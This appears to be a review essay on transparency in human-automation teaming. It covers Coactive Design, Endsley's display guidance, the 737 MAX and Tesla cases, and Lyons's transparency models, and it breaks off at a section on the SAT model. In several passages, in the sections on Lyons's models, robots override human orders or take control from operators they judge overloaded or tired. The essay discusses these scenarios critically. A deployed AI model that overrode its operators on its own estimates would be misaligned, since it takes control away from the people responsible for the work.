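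A win over 25 other teams is strong evidence for the finished system but much weaker evidence for the three requirements, because the teams also differed in their walking algorithms, programmers and operators. No team entered the same robot with one of the requirements removed. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without the method, but they claim that others can repeat the method and that it supplies criteria for judging a design. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* describes the approach as "validated" by this kind of work and by earlier work on drones, but that word is too strong for the competition result.

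An episode during development comes closer to a test. The team tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of actions and playing it back. This often failed because the robot couldn't check its grasp and the operator had no chance to. The team then had the script play one step at a time with a preview of the next action, which added observability and predictability. But the operator could still only abort a script that was going wrong, so the final version also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

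In the competition, the operator used about ten scripts per hose run, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered each time. This sequence of versions suggests that seeing and predicting an action are of limited use to someone who can't change it. But the team reports no failure rates for the earlier versions, and it was also gaining practice over time.

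The group's controlled experiment demonstrates the problem more clearly than the remedy. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had 24 Delft students each play the block-collecting game with a software agent as partner. The two had to deliver coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order, and neither could see the other. Every student played under four conditions. In the first, the student commanded each of the agent's actions. In the second, one command covered several actions. In the third, the agent chose which room to search, and in the fourth, it did everything after a single command. The agent never made a mistake, but it reported only when it had finished a task.

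As the agent's autonomy rose, the students found it less demanding to work with but harder to follow. In the fourth condition, the agent blocked the student's way into a room far more often than in any other, and the two sometimes wasted effort by carrying blocks of the same colour. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose the third condition and 17% chose the fourth.

The effect on speed is less clear. As the researchers had predicted, average completion times fell and then rose as autonomy increased, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). They point out that the most autonomous condition was not the fastest for 83% of the students, but with four conditions, chance alone would give 75%.

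The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the three requirements. The students ranked their awareness of the agent's "current and future" actions in a single question, which combines observability and predictability. They also had fewer commands available as the agent gained autonomy, so directability changed too. Most importantly, no condition gave the fully autonomous agent a way to share what it knew or planned. The results show that autonomy without support for coordination has drawbacks, but it remains unknown whether meeting the three requirements would have removed them, or which requirement would have mattered most.

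### Effort and judgement

Filling in the table takes a lot of work. If every member takes a turn as performer, with the others as supporters, a team of two needs four ratings for each capacity and a team of five needs 25. The ratings also go out of date. In the hose task, the operator could not sense the hose until the team built a video link, so the correct colour changed halfway through the project.

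Johnson and colleagues reply that the analysis saves effort overall because it shows which work is worth doing. They had nine months to prepare for the competition, and the table helped them decide not to spend any of that time on software to recognise the hose, which the operator could recognise at a glance. Their claim is plausible, though they don't report how long the analysis took.

The colours also depend on judgement, so two analysts could colour the same row differently and derive different requirements from it. Yellow covers any performer that is less than perfectly reliable, so a robot that drops one mug in a thousand could get the same rating as one that drops one in five. More precise ratings would bring back an old problem, the need for large amounts of human performance data calibrated to each new design. Jamieson and Skraaning, writing about levels of automation, quote a 1985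 complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines depended on such data. Coactive Design avoids this need by letting analysts start with rough estimates and correct them as the design develops. It will work best where a mistake shows up early and does little harm, as it did in a simulator. An analyst who wrongly colours an aircraft's autopilot green may not discover the mistake until the crew needs help that the design doesn't provide.

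Other researchers have adopted the vocabulary. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), for example, includes OPD in its list of abbreviations. Wider use doesn't show that the method produces better teams, and the IHMC group has explained why a good final score wouldn't show it either. *RT4T* gives the hypothetical example of two robots that each finish a course in five minutes. One has twice the top speed of the other but loses its advantage through bad navigation, and the finishing times reveal neither fact. The group therefore proposes measuring what options a team has before it starts and how well it uses them during the work, as well as the final result.

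## Endsley's guidance on understandable and predictable automation

An engineer who uses Coactive Design learns what the operator has to see or predict, but still has to decide how to make that possible. Mica Endsley, who proposed the three levels of situation awareness and later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force, has written detailed advice on this step, most of it about the display.

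Endsley bases her advice on a definition from *Designing for Situation Awareness*, her 2003 book with Bolte and Jones, which defines transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research for the US Air Force, adopted the definition nearly twenty years later.

### What, why and what next

In her slides *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) separates three questions about a system. Understandability is about what the system is doing, and predictability is about what it will do next. She adds a third heading, "system transparency", for why it is doing it. Wiener heard the same three questions on the early computerised flight decks.

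An operator can know what automation is doing without knowing why or what it will do next. Suppose a car with automatic speed control brakes on an empty motorway. The driver can feel the braking but may not know that the car's radar has mistaken a bridge for a stopped vehicle. Without knowing the reason, she can't tell whether the car will stop or speed up again. A driver who drives under the same bridge every day may predict the braking perfectly without knowing its cause.

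Endsley's terms are not quite consistent. Transparency covers the whole idea in the 2003 definition but only the "why" in the 2018 slides. In a 2019 talk, *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley again uses it for the whole idea and adds what the system does and doesn't know about the situation, and whether it can handle present and upcoming conditions. Her later work keeps this wider sense.

The additions matter for trust because an operator might know exactly what a system will do and still not know whether it will work. In the 2018 slides, Endsley suggests four questions for someone deciding how far to rely on automation: whether it is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is within the conditions its programmers planned for, and whether its actions will meet the operator's goals.

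### The automation conundrum

Endsley's guidance addresses a problem that she called the automation conundrum in a 2017 paper, *From Here to Autonomy*. As Endsley (2023) restates it in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. Automation can increase by handling more functions, running for longer, working at a higher level or carrying out longer sequences of tasks.

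In *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, testimony to the US House of Representatives at a hearing on the Boeing 737 MAX, Endsley (2019) names three causes of low situation awareness. Displays may lack cues that operators need. People are poor at watching automation for long periods, especially when they trust it. People who watch a task also understand less of what is happening than people who perform it. Better displays directly address only the first cause. Endsley said that the loss of engagement is hard to overcome even when the design is good and the operator is vigilant.

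Figures in her 2018 slides show how quickly a machine can become reliable enough to cause this trouble. Waymo's test cars in California averaged 1,244 miles between disengagements in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017. (A disengagement occurs when the automation hands back control or the test driver takes it.) At the 2017 rate, someone who drove 40 miles a day would go about 140 days between disengagements, long enough to stop watching. Yet Endsley puts human drivers at 491,641 miles per crash and concludes that the cars still needed an alert person. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many disengagements would not have ended in a crash.

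Despite the conundrum, better automation can still make the whole system safer. Suppose the automation fails on one trip in 100 and the operator catches nine failures in ten. One trip in 1,000 then ends badly. If a better version fails on one trip in 10,000 but its bored operator catches only half the failures, one trip in 20,000 ends badly. The danger is that a designer will assume the operator still catches nine in ten and expect one bad trip in 100,000, which is a fifth of the actual rate.

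### Transparency among the other guidelines

The 2018 slides list transparency as one of several things an interface should provide. The others support situation awareness in different ways.

One part of Endsley's guidance is to present clearly the information an operator needs at each level of awareness. For perception, the display has to contain the relevant data. For comprehension, it should integrate the data, so that the operator doesn't have to combine readings from several places the way Sarter and Woods's pilots had to. A fuel gauge supports perception. A display that compares the fuel with the distance to the destination supports comprehension, and one that marks where the fuel will run out supports projection.

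Endsley also recommends making the automation's state, its modes and the limits of the conditions it can handle salient. This mainly helps perception. Integrated information is of little use if the mode has changed and the operator is still interpreting the information as if it hadn't. Endsley also recommends supporting operators during transitions between modes, including unexpected returns to manual control.

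Automation with many modes and long chains of logic is hard to learn, so low complexity helps users form a mental model of it. Like Sarter and Woods's advice to reduce the number of modes, this guideline partly concerns the design of the machine itself.

The display should also show how confident the system is. The National Academies committee uses a model from Endsley and Jones in which uncertainty arises at four points. A self-driving car's camera may be dirty, which makes the data uncertain. The car may also be uncertain whether a shape is a child or a bin (comprehension), whether the child will step into the road (projection), and whether braking will avoid a collision (decision). A driver who saw only "80% confident" wouldn't know which of these was in doubt, or whether to clean the camera or brake. Endsley and Kiris found in 1994 that the way a system showed its confidence significantly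 affected how long people took to decide.

Making automation understandable and predictable does not keep an operator engaged in a task that the machine performs. Endsley's 2017 model covers engagement through separate choices about which functions to automate, to what extent and when.

### The Tesla

For six months, Endsley recorded her own experience of driving a Tesla Model S with its automated features, and she published the results in 2017. The problems she found included mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, and distraction. One expert driver's record can be used to identify problems but not to estimate how common they are. She then evaluated the car against her design principles, and later used it as the worked example of her method for designing transparent displays.

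In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley says that automation makes a driver's situation awareness more variable rather than simply lowering it. Awareness can improve while the car steers, because the driver is free to look around, and deteriorate when the driver grows complacent or has too little information about what the car is doing. The driver probably won't notice the difference. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between people's measured awareness and their own opinion of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, 46% believed that Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported relying on it too much.

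In a car of this kind, turning the wheel cancels the automatic steering but leaves the automatic speed control on. Under Endsley's principles, the display should at that moment make it hard to miss that the automatic steering is off and the speed control is still on. A small icon that changes colour would meet the requirement to display the mode but not the requirement for salience.

Suppose the lane markings ahead are worn away. Throughout the drive, the display should have shown which markings the car could detect and its level of confidence in each, so that the driver could compare this with the road. As the markings faded, the display should have warned her that the car was approaching the limit of what it could handle. A message that appears only when the automated steering disengages would be accurate but too late for her to use.

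How early the warning must come depends on what the driver is doing. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over a vehicle. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than half a mile in that time. If its cameras can't judge the markings that far ahead, no display can give a distracted driver enough notice, and safety depends on her watching the road.

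### The 737 MAX

The 2019 hearing concerned the crashes of a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with new, larger engines and added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to keep the aircraft's pitch stable. MCAS adjusted the trim, which holds the nose up or down without constant pressure on the controls. It relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. In both accidents this sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

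MCAS was not in the pilots' flight manuals. According to Endsley, the cockpit had no display showing that MCAS was adjusting the trim or that its data were wrong. The crews received warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, but these warnings reflected consequences of the sensor fault and gave the pilots more to do.

In her talk two months before the hearing, Endsley illustrated transparency with two indications for this aircraft, "MCAS" and "AOA Disagree" (angle of attack). Her testimony describes in more detail what the pilots should have seen. The last column below explains what they could have concluded from each indication.

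| When | What the display should show | What the pilots could conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings | The sensor data and the disagreement | At least one reading is wrong, and so may be anything based on it |
| Each time MCAS engages | That MCAS is acting, and its effect on the trim | The automation is lowering the nose |
| Bad data affect MCAS | An MCAS warning unlike any other alert | The airspeed and altitude warnings may share a cause |
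| The pilots turn MCAS off | That it is off | It has stopped moving the trim |

The first row is important because it shows the automation's inputs as well as its actions. A display of only the software's assessment and response would have shown a dangerously high angle of attack and a sensible correction. It would have explained what the system was doing and why, but the explanation would have been based on a false reading. With the raw readings beside it, a pilot could check whether the automation's actions fit the aircraft's actual state.

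Boeing offered the angle-of-attack display as an option. The Eno Center for Transportation, a US policy organisation, traces the disagreement light to an airline's request on the previous model of the 737. Endsley points out that airlines may not have known they needed the display, because they had so little information about MCAS. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, had already required automation to keep users informed of its "operating mode, intent, function, and output".

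Better displays might not have saved either aircraft, because a light labelled "MCAS" would have meant little to pilots who had never heard of it. Endsley therefore also recommends training, including practice with failures in a simulator. She cites a NASA study in which the probability of a correct response was 86% for standard emergencies that pilots had trained for extensively and 7% for emergencies they had not trained for.

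The FAA had issued a directive about MCAS before the Ethiopian flight, and the crew used the correct switch to cut off the electric trim. They were flying too fast to trim the aircraft by hand, so they held the nose up by force for about two and a half minutes. They then turned the electric trim back on, presumably because they could no longer manage, and MCAS started again. They knew at least part of what was wrong but could not fix it, so the aircraft lacked directability as well as observability. Saghafian and colleagues similarly distinguish transparency from oversight, which also requires the power to intervene.

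Endsley's list of seven principles for preventing such accidents reflects this. Transparency comes third, after reliability and the user's command of the automation. Her first remedy for MCAS was to make it compare both sensors and shut down if they disagreed significantly.

### Display transparency and explainability

The National Academies committee divides transparency into two components. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of the AI system's actions, as part of situation awareness. Explainability provides information "in a backward-looking manner" about the logic or reasoning behind an action or recommendation. Its main use is to improve the operator's mental model.

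The prepublication copy of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021) lists Endsley as chair of the committee that wrote it. She had already separated the two ideas in her 2019 talk, so the report is more a committee's endorsement of her distinction than independent support for it.

For example, if a ship's navigation system turns to port to avoid another vessel, display transparency would let the officer on watch see that the ship will pass behind the other vessel and be back on course in four minutes. An explanation after the watch might show her which alternatives the system evaluated and that it ranks turning above slowing down. This comes too late to help her supervise that turn, but she will know better what to expect next time.

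Explanations usually give reasons, but a display can give them too, as when it shows the officer why the ship is turning. The two differ mainly in when the information arrives and what the operator does with it. The timing has exceptions, since the committee notes that a system may explain a decision before acting on it. A doctor with an hour to consider an AI system's recommendation could use an explanation to make the decision. The committee expects operators to rely on the display when time is short, as in much military work, although Christopher Miller argues that people in those conditions are too busy to take in such information.

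Explanations can make trust less well calibrated. The committee cites studies in which they increased people's trust even though they contained no meaningful new information. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley adds that current techniques for explaining AI systems have often helped developers more than users. She cites research by Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily form very inaccurate mental models of AI and that these models are hard to correct.

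Endsley's later work expands the role of the display. *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (Endsley, 2023) groups the information that people and AI systems need to share into three kinds of awareness. Taskwork awareness concerns the job and its surroundings. Agent awareness concerns the AI system, including how well it is performing and whether it can handle upcoming situations. Teamwork awareness concerns coordination between the people and the AI system, such as who is responsible for which function. Endsley's webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* describes display transparency as "current and prospective" and explainable AI as mainly retrospective. Predictability, half of the 2003 definition, therefore depends mostly on the display.

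### Can a display make a system predictable?

The 2003 definition treats predictability as a property of the system, but a display changes only what the operator knows. This difference hardly matters when the system's plan is already set. For example, if an autopilot is going to level off at 8,000 feet, displaying that altitude lets a pilot predict the level-off even after forgetting how the current mode works.

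A display of this kind is useful only as far ahead as the system has a plan. A driver deciding whether to use the automatic steering on a wet night needs to know how it generally behaves in rain, and she can't learn this from the car's planned actions for the next ten seconds. She needs a mental model of the system, or at least a record of the car's performance in similar weather.

Even the short forecast loses its value when the system is erratic. If a drone changes its route every few seconds, the operator has to keep reading even an accurate display to follow it, and she can't plan around it. If the cause is a bad sensor, the displayed forecast may also be wrong. Endsley deals with erratic behaviour mainly by other means. In the MCAS case, she asked for a second sensor, a way to shut the software down, and a display that showed what had gone wrong.

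Systems that learn are harder to predict, because they may behave sensibly and still differ from what the operator remembers. In her 2019 talk, Endsley noted that developers may update them daily, weekly or monthly, so an organisation "can't just train once and be done". *Ironies of artificial intelligence* gives the general rule that the more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less well people understand it. Endsley thinks a real-time display can partly make up for this by reflecting changes in the system's abilities that users haven't kept up with. For example, a car that has learned to handle roundabouts could show, as it approaches one, that it intends to drive through without help.

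There is some evidence that displays help. A review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues found significant support for using transparency to counter the effects of being out of the loop. But the National Academies committee found that the information given to operators varies widely across transparency studies, and that more research is needed to establish which kinds are worth showing in real time.

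For a learning system, Endsley wants refresher training when its abilities change and tests with human users before each new version goes into service, in addition to the display. She warns that even a good display may not help people who rely on the AI and have turned their attention elsewhere.

Another limit is that a display can warn that the AI is in a situation it can't handle only if something in the system detects this. A vision system that has never encountered a kind of obstacle may misidentify it and report high confidence, and the display will then show both the wrong identification and the unwarranted confidence. Endsley says that AI systems need to develop "meta-awareness" of their own limits, and her committee asked for research on how to show operators that a system is near its limits when the system can't recognise this itself.

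## Lyons's robot-to-human and robot-of-human transparency

Most of what Endsley wants on a display concerns the machine and the situation around it. A robot that works with people may also hold information about them, such as which tasks they are handling and how busy they seem. In *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), Joseph Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, argues that the robot should convey this information too. He uses "robot-to-human transparency" for what a robot conveys about its purpose, task, reasoning and environment, and "robot-of-human transparency" for what it conveys about its awareness of the human and of the division of work between them.

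### Three narrower versions

Lyons complained that researchers had limited transparency to explanations of odd behaviour, reliability figures, and attempts to describe how a system does its analysis. He thought all of these were useful but objected that researchers had treated each in isolation. He discussed three studies as examples.

In the earliest of them, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), transparency amounts to information about when a system tends to make errors. Students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with the help of an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless someone had explained why the aid might err.

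Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, counted a robot as transparent if it explained its behaviour. After watching a delivery robot in a hospital, they ran an experiment that varied a robot's autonomy and whether it explained itself. People gave the more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and themselves and other participants less. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less, but did not blame the robot any less.

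The remaining study, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), examined an automated system for telling friend from enemy in combat. Transparency here meant the user's understanding of how reliable the system was. According to Lyons, knowing this helped people calibrate their trust.

Lyons's summaries of the other two studies are more favourable to transparency than the original findings. He writes that the explanations in the camouflage study helped users calibrate their trust. But Dzindolet and colleagues found that knowing why the aid might err increased trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted", so the explanation repaired trust in good aids but also encouraged people to rely on poor ones.

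Lyons also says that transparency led people to blame a highly autonomous robot more. Kim and Hinds, however, report in their abstract that transparency reduced blame, and did so more when the robot was more autonomous. Either result fits Lyons's conclusion that transparency matters more as autonomy increases, but only for blame. The experiment doesn't show whether transparency helped people supervise the robot better.

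The link between autonomy and blame is inconsistent across studies. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites one study in which people blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as a human, and another in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that appeared to have less agency.

### What the robot conveys about itself

Lyons sorts the information into six "models", or bodies of knowledge that the robot and its human partner should share. Four belong to robot-to-human transparency. His main example is a flying search-and-rescue robot. It finds out where the emergency is, calculates a route, travels there, searches for victims, checks them for life signs, notifies emergency personnel and returns to base.

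The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and how it treats people in general. Lyons compares the second part to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which are broad rules of conduct rather than instructions for a task. If a robot can override a human order, for instance, its operator should know beforehand when and why it would do so, so that she doesn't mistake an override for a fault.

The task model covers what the robot is doing now, including the steps of the task, the robot's current goal, its progress, its capabilities in the present conditions and any errors it has made. Suppose the rescue robot hovers in one spot for a long time, and the operator's map shows only that it has stopped. If the robot reports that it is checking a victim for life signs, the hovering makes sense and she can leave it alone. If it is supposed to be returning to base, hovering suggests that something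 is wrong.

Information about the robot's capability belongs here because people can act on it. The robot might report that the search area is mountainous and that its sensors detect life signs less reliably there. The operator could then send a different machine or a human search party, or keep using the robot but treat its results with more caution.

The analytical model covers how the robot reaches its decisions. Lyons imagines a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. If the operator knows this and learns that someone has compromised the ground sensors, she can take over more of the navigation. The robot may not detect the problem, so she has to know beforehand that it depends on those sensors. The 737 MAX pilots lacked this kind of knowledge about MCAS.

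The environment model covers the robot's information about its surroundings, including terrain, weather, possible threats and time pressure. An operator who has this information can compare it with her own and adjust her trust in the robot, for example when a drone climbs to avoid a threat and reports that its sensors work less well at that height.

These models overlap. Lyons puts the mountain example under the task model and the altitude example under the environment model, although in both the operator learns that conditions have made the sensors less reliable. According to *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, the environment model teaches the operator how the system senses its surroundings, which could equally belong to the analytical model. Under the environment model, Lyons also asks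 that military robots cope with sudden shifts from long inactivity to intense activity, which concerns how the robot performs rather than what it conveys.

### What the robot conveys about the person

Robot-of-human transparency has two models. In the teamwork model, the robot conveys which tasks it is responsible for, which are the human's, and how autonomously it is currently operating. Lyons suggests describing this division of tasks with the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out in 2000: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The rescue robot might do the first two alone and leave the operator to decide whether to call a medical team.

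An operator who knows how the work is divided can anticipate some of the robot's actions, so Lyons connects this model with predictability. The operator can also see which jobs nobody is doing. A clear indication of who controlled the thrust would have helped the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator who overlooked the automatic throttle. Lyons adds that operators should be able to switch between levels of automation when time is short. Johnson and colleagues call this directability, and it requires more than giving operators information.

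In the human state model, the robot shows the person what it understands about her cognitive, emotional and physical condition. If she seems overloaded, it might recommend taking on more of the work while she recovers. If she seems frustrated, angry or afraid, it might ask whether she needs help or more information. If she is dangerously tired, it might alert her or even take control. In the milder cases, she can accept the offer, refuse it or ask for something else.

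Lyons says that such systems also need to understand the user's goals, but he gives goals no model of their own, which is a significant gap. The teamwork model covers who does what, and the human state model covers the person's condition. When the flight management system deleted the altitude limits after a runway change, the pilots already knew that the automation was flying the descent, and their stress levels were not the problem. They needed to know that the system no longer had the limits they still meant to keep.

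### Sensing a person and telling them about it

Lyons's definition of robot-of-human transparency requires the robot to monitor the person and tell them what it has registered about them. Readers often take the term to mean monitoring alone. The table shows the difference between monitoring and transparency for a robot whose software estimates that its operator is overloaded.

| What the robot does | What the operator learns |
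| --- | --- |
| Records the estimate | Nothing |
| Quietly takes over route planning | That the route has changed, if she notices |
| Shows that it rates her workload as high | The robot's estimate, which she can compare with her own |
| Shows the estimate and offers to take over route planning | The estimate and what the robot proposes to do about it |

Only the last two rows are robot-of-human transparency. A robot that monitors people without telling them can make matters worse. Suppose the rescue robot withholds minor reports because it estimates that the operator's workload is high. Even if the estimate is correct and withholding the reports is sensible, she may think the robot has found nothing.

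Lyons blurs the distinction between a robot being aware of the human and communicating that awareness. He introduces robot-of-human transparency as a need to "communicate an awareness" of the human, but the forerunners he gives are cars that intervene when they detect unsafe driving. His discussion of the human state model also begins with communication, then moves on to what the robot should sense and how it should respond. A question such as "Do you need help?" tells the operator something, but not whether the robot has detected frustration or simply asks everyone at regular intervals. Lyons ends with a quotation from the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki, which he presents as a point about transparency. The quotation lists what the machine must understand about the human, including the person's state and intent, but does not require the machine to communicate any of this.

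Later writers have also shifted from what the robot communicates about the human to what it senses or does. Bhaskara defines robot-of-human transparency as communication but illustrates it with a robot that needs to sense distress. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues, including Lyons, cite the 2013 paper for the idea that physiological sensors could make an agent more aware of human limits. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) gives Lyons's definition correctly but then uses the term for actions a robot takes based on information from the human.

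In *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, Lyons and Havig (2014) say the human state model should display measures such as workload, stress and performance trends. They say the teamwork model should show the division of labour in real time, updating as the partners trade tasks.

### Shared intent and shared awareness

In the same paper, Lyons and Havig define transparency as a method for establishing "shared intent and shared awareness" between a human and a machine. Chen and colleagues treat it as a quality of an interface, and Endsley's 2003 definition makes it a property of the system. A method can include anything that produces the shared understanding, such as a display, a training course or the robot's shape.

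Of the definitions so far, this one comes closest to describing mutual understanding between partners. But in nearly everything Lyons and Havig propose, information goes from the machine to the person. They say little about how a person makes her intentions clear to the robot. Holder and colleagues note that far fewer studies have examined how information flows from users back to the agent.

Shared awareness includes all six models except the intentional one. Practical suggestions include a diagram of the task with a marker that moves as the robot completes each step. If the robot loses its signal, the map could show where it might be, based on its earlier waypoints. A status board like the ones in hospitals could show the condition of every robot and highlight the most important items. If a drone can track its own fuel but can't hand its job to another drone, the operator would need to see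 the fuel level in time to send a replacement.

When a robot turns up somewhere unexpected, Lyons and Havig recommend a quick spoken report like the one a soldier gives a commanding officer. The report should cover when the plan changed, why it changed, and what the robot did or didn't accomplish as a result, and can leave the details for later.

Shared intent covers the robot's purpose and its social intent. Lyons and Havig never define social intent precisely, but they use the term for the robot's disposition towards people, including its manners, apparent goodwill and the rules of conduct it follows. Pedestrians and other drivers would benefit from knowing an autonomous car's driving etiquette, especially in bad weather or heavy traffic. A soldier who knows which principles of the law of armed conflict a robot follows can better judge how much initiative to allow it.

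Social intent is supposed to help people anticipate many of a robot's actions, including ones it has not yet planned. After a typhoon, for example, a drone might leave its flight plan to look for people in need, and an operator who doesn't understand why may override it. A display of the current plan, such as Endsley recommends, helps less when the plan changes for a reason the operator hasn't seen before. A general understanding of the robot's priorities might help the operator make sense of the change.

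### Training, appearance and manners

Lyons suggests that people can gain much of this general understanding through training. Instruction can cover the robot's purpose and how it makes decisions. Exercises with the robot or experience on the job can show them how it carries out tasks, responds to its surroundings, shares work and adapts to a person's condition. Designers can then focus displays on information that changes during the task.

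Training should cover the robot's limits. Lyons cites a study by Rovira and colleagues in which highly reliable automation led to complacency, while people using unreliable automation adopted better calibration strategies. He also warns against relying on experiments in which novices spend a short time with a robot, because a deeper understanding could change how they see it and how much they rely on it.

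Holder and colleagues write that training often falls short because vendors' trainers tend to use polished data that show what the product does especially well. Holder and colleagues recommend using real data from the site where the system will be used, and want users to see it perform badly before they encounter its weaknesses at work.

Appearance can also convey purpose. Lyons and Havig advise designers to match a robot's form to its function as closely as they can. A robot that loads trucks needs human features less than one that talks to customers, and a security robot's size or visible weapon might deter people. They cite a study in which people rated robots with spider legs as more aggressive than robots with ordinary legs or tracks.

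These cues work through expectations, which can be wrong. In a study by Eyssel and Hegel, people judged a robot with short hair better suited to security and repairs, and one with long hair better suited to care, although hair length is no evidence of what a robot can do. People can also react in opposite ways to the same signal from different robots. *Who is responsible?* cites a study in which adolescents liked a "female" robot less when it expressed negative emotions but liked a "male" robot more when it did.

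Manners also affect how people respond to automation. Parasuraman and Miller found in 2004 that people trusted an automated tool more, and performed better with it, when its messages were patient rather than impatient. Lyons and Havig suggest that a service robot could use gaze to show whom it is attending to, and they discuss robots that display guilt to show awareness of having acted against a person's wishes.

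### Does the list leave anything out?

At the end of the 2013 paper, Lyons describes his version of transparency as a more comprehensive treatment of the information an operator "may need or want". Nearly any fact about a robot would fit that description. Lyons also gives appearance and etiquette a role in transparency, so a new voice, a fuel gauge and an explanation of the robot's algorithms could all count as increasing it.

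This breadth is useful to designers because the six models work as a checklist, which might have prompted someone to ask what the MCAS pilots knew about the software's purpose. It causes more trouble in research, where two experiments could each claim to increase transparency without giving people any of the same information, and comparing their results would be of little use. Users also may not divide the subject as Lyons does. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* found three factors in how people perceive a robot's transparency, one of which was difficulty understanding both how the robot works and what it is trying to do.

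A robot that conveyed everything on the list would probably overwhelm its operator. Bhaskara reviewed five experiments and found that information about an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but further information sometimes made it worse. Lyons had already warned that crowded displays may confuse and frustrate people, and he and Havig say designers must fit the type and amount of information to the situation.

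That reply is reasonable, but it leaves the designer to fit the models to the task. Holder and colleagues later advised design teams to study the work first, then identify what each human and each agent needs to know and plan how they will exchange it. Coactive Design is a more detailed method for doing this. A designer could take candidate items from Lyons's models and keep those that support a relationship in its interdependence table.

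### When the robot is wrong about the person

The teamwork model is comparatively safe because a robot can usually keep an accurate record of its own mode and assigned tasks. But it has to estimate a person's workload or mood from indirect signs. A raised heart rate, for example, could come from fear or from climbing stairs. If the robot misreads the signs and takes control from an operator who was coping well, she has to deal with the mistake. Lyons limits taking control to cases in which the person's condition could cause a safety problem, but the robot would have to identify those cases from its own estimate.

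Showing a person the estimate is a partial remedy, because she can then dispute it. But she won't always be right, since people are poor judges of their own situation awareness. An operator may dismiss a fatigue warning because it is wrong or because she is too tired to judge it.

Even an accurate display of the operator's stress can be intrusive. It gives a busy operator one more thing to read, and she may reasonably worry about who else can read it. Lyons and Havig propose displaying stress and performance trends but do not discuss whether a supervisor should see them. A designer could avoid some of this by having the robot simply offer help, such as "I can plan the route if you want", and show its estimate of her stress only on request. The operator would learn less about what the robot has detected, but the offer may be all she needs in the moment.

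*Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming* (Lakhmani, 2019) provides some evidence on the drawbacks of a more attentive robot. Participants worked with a simulated robot on a military search task. The interface showed some participants only the robot's decision-making, and showed others the robot's prediction of their own decision-making as well. Some robots only gave information, while others also asked for it.

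Participants found the robots that asked questions more likeable and intelligent, but missed more targets when working with them. Answering the robot also reduced the number of correct identifications, though only when the robot showed just its own reasoning. Seeing the robot's prediction may have made its questions easier to answer. Lakhmani tested predictions about decisions, which are closer to the goals for which Lyons proposed no model than to workload or emotion.

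### Goodwill as a signal

Lyons and Havig suggest that a robot might tell its partner that a recommendation is "in your best interests", based on its assessment of the person's goals. They reason that people trust one another for benevolence and integrity as well as ability, and that similar factors may matter with robots. But a designer can attach this sentence to every recommendation, good or bad. It would then not help the operator tell good recommendations from bad ones, but it could still make her more willing to accept them. A display of guilt has the same weakness if the robot shows it after every complaint.

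A robot's social signal is informative if a different robot would have given a different signal. When a robot says, "I recommend the northern route because you asked to avoid the river," the person learns what the robot takes her goal to be and can correct it. A statement that the robot will always stop for pedestrians is informative if its software enforces that rule. A general assurance of goodwill is uninformative because any robot could give it, although it might help someone who distrusts a reliable robot for no good reason.

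Lyons and Havig were aware of part of the problem. They warn designers about "misaligned perceptions", leave open how human a robot should seem, and offer their proposals for discussion and later testing. Such tests need to vary the information a robot gives separately from its manner. If a study changes a robot's explanations and its friendliness together, a rise in trust could come entirely from the friendliness. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people videos of a home healthcare robot that contradicted a user's memory, and varied the robot's transparency and sociability independently.

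## The SAT model and its turn to two-way communication

Lyons's six models give designers a long list of things a robot might convey. In 2014 Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a shorter list. Their situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model sorts information about an agent into three levels. Researchers can build several displays for the same agent, each with one more level than the last, and measure how the extra information affects the operator.

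Chen and colleagues define transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface", meaning how well the interface enables an operator to understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Of the definitions so far, this one comes closest to treating transparency as information on a display. It leaves out understanding that comes from elsewhere, such as what an operator may learn about how a robot behaves over several years of working with it.

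### Three levels of information

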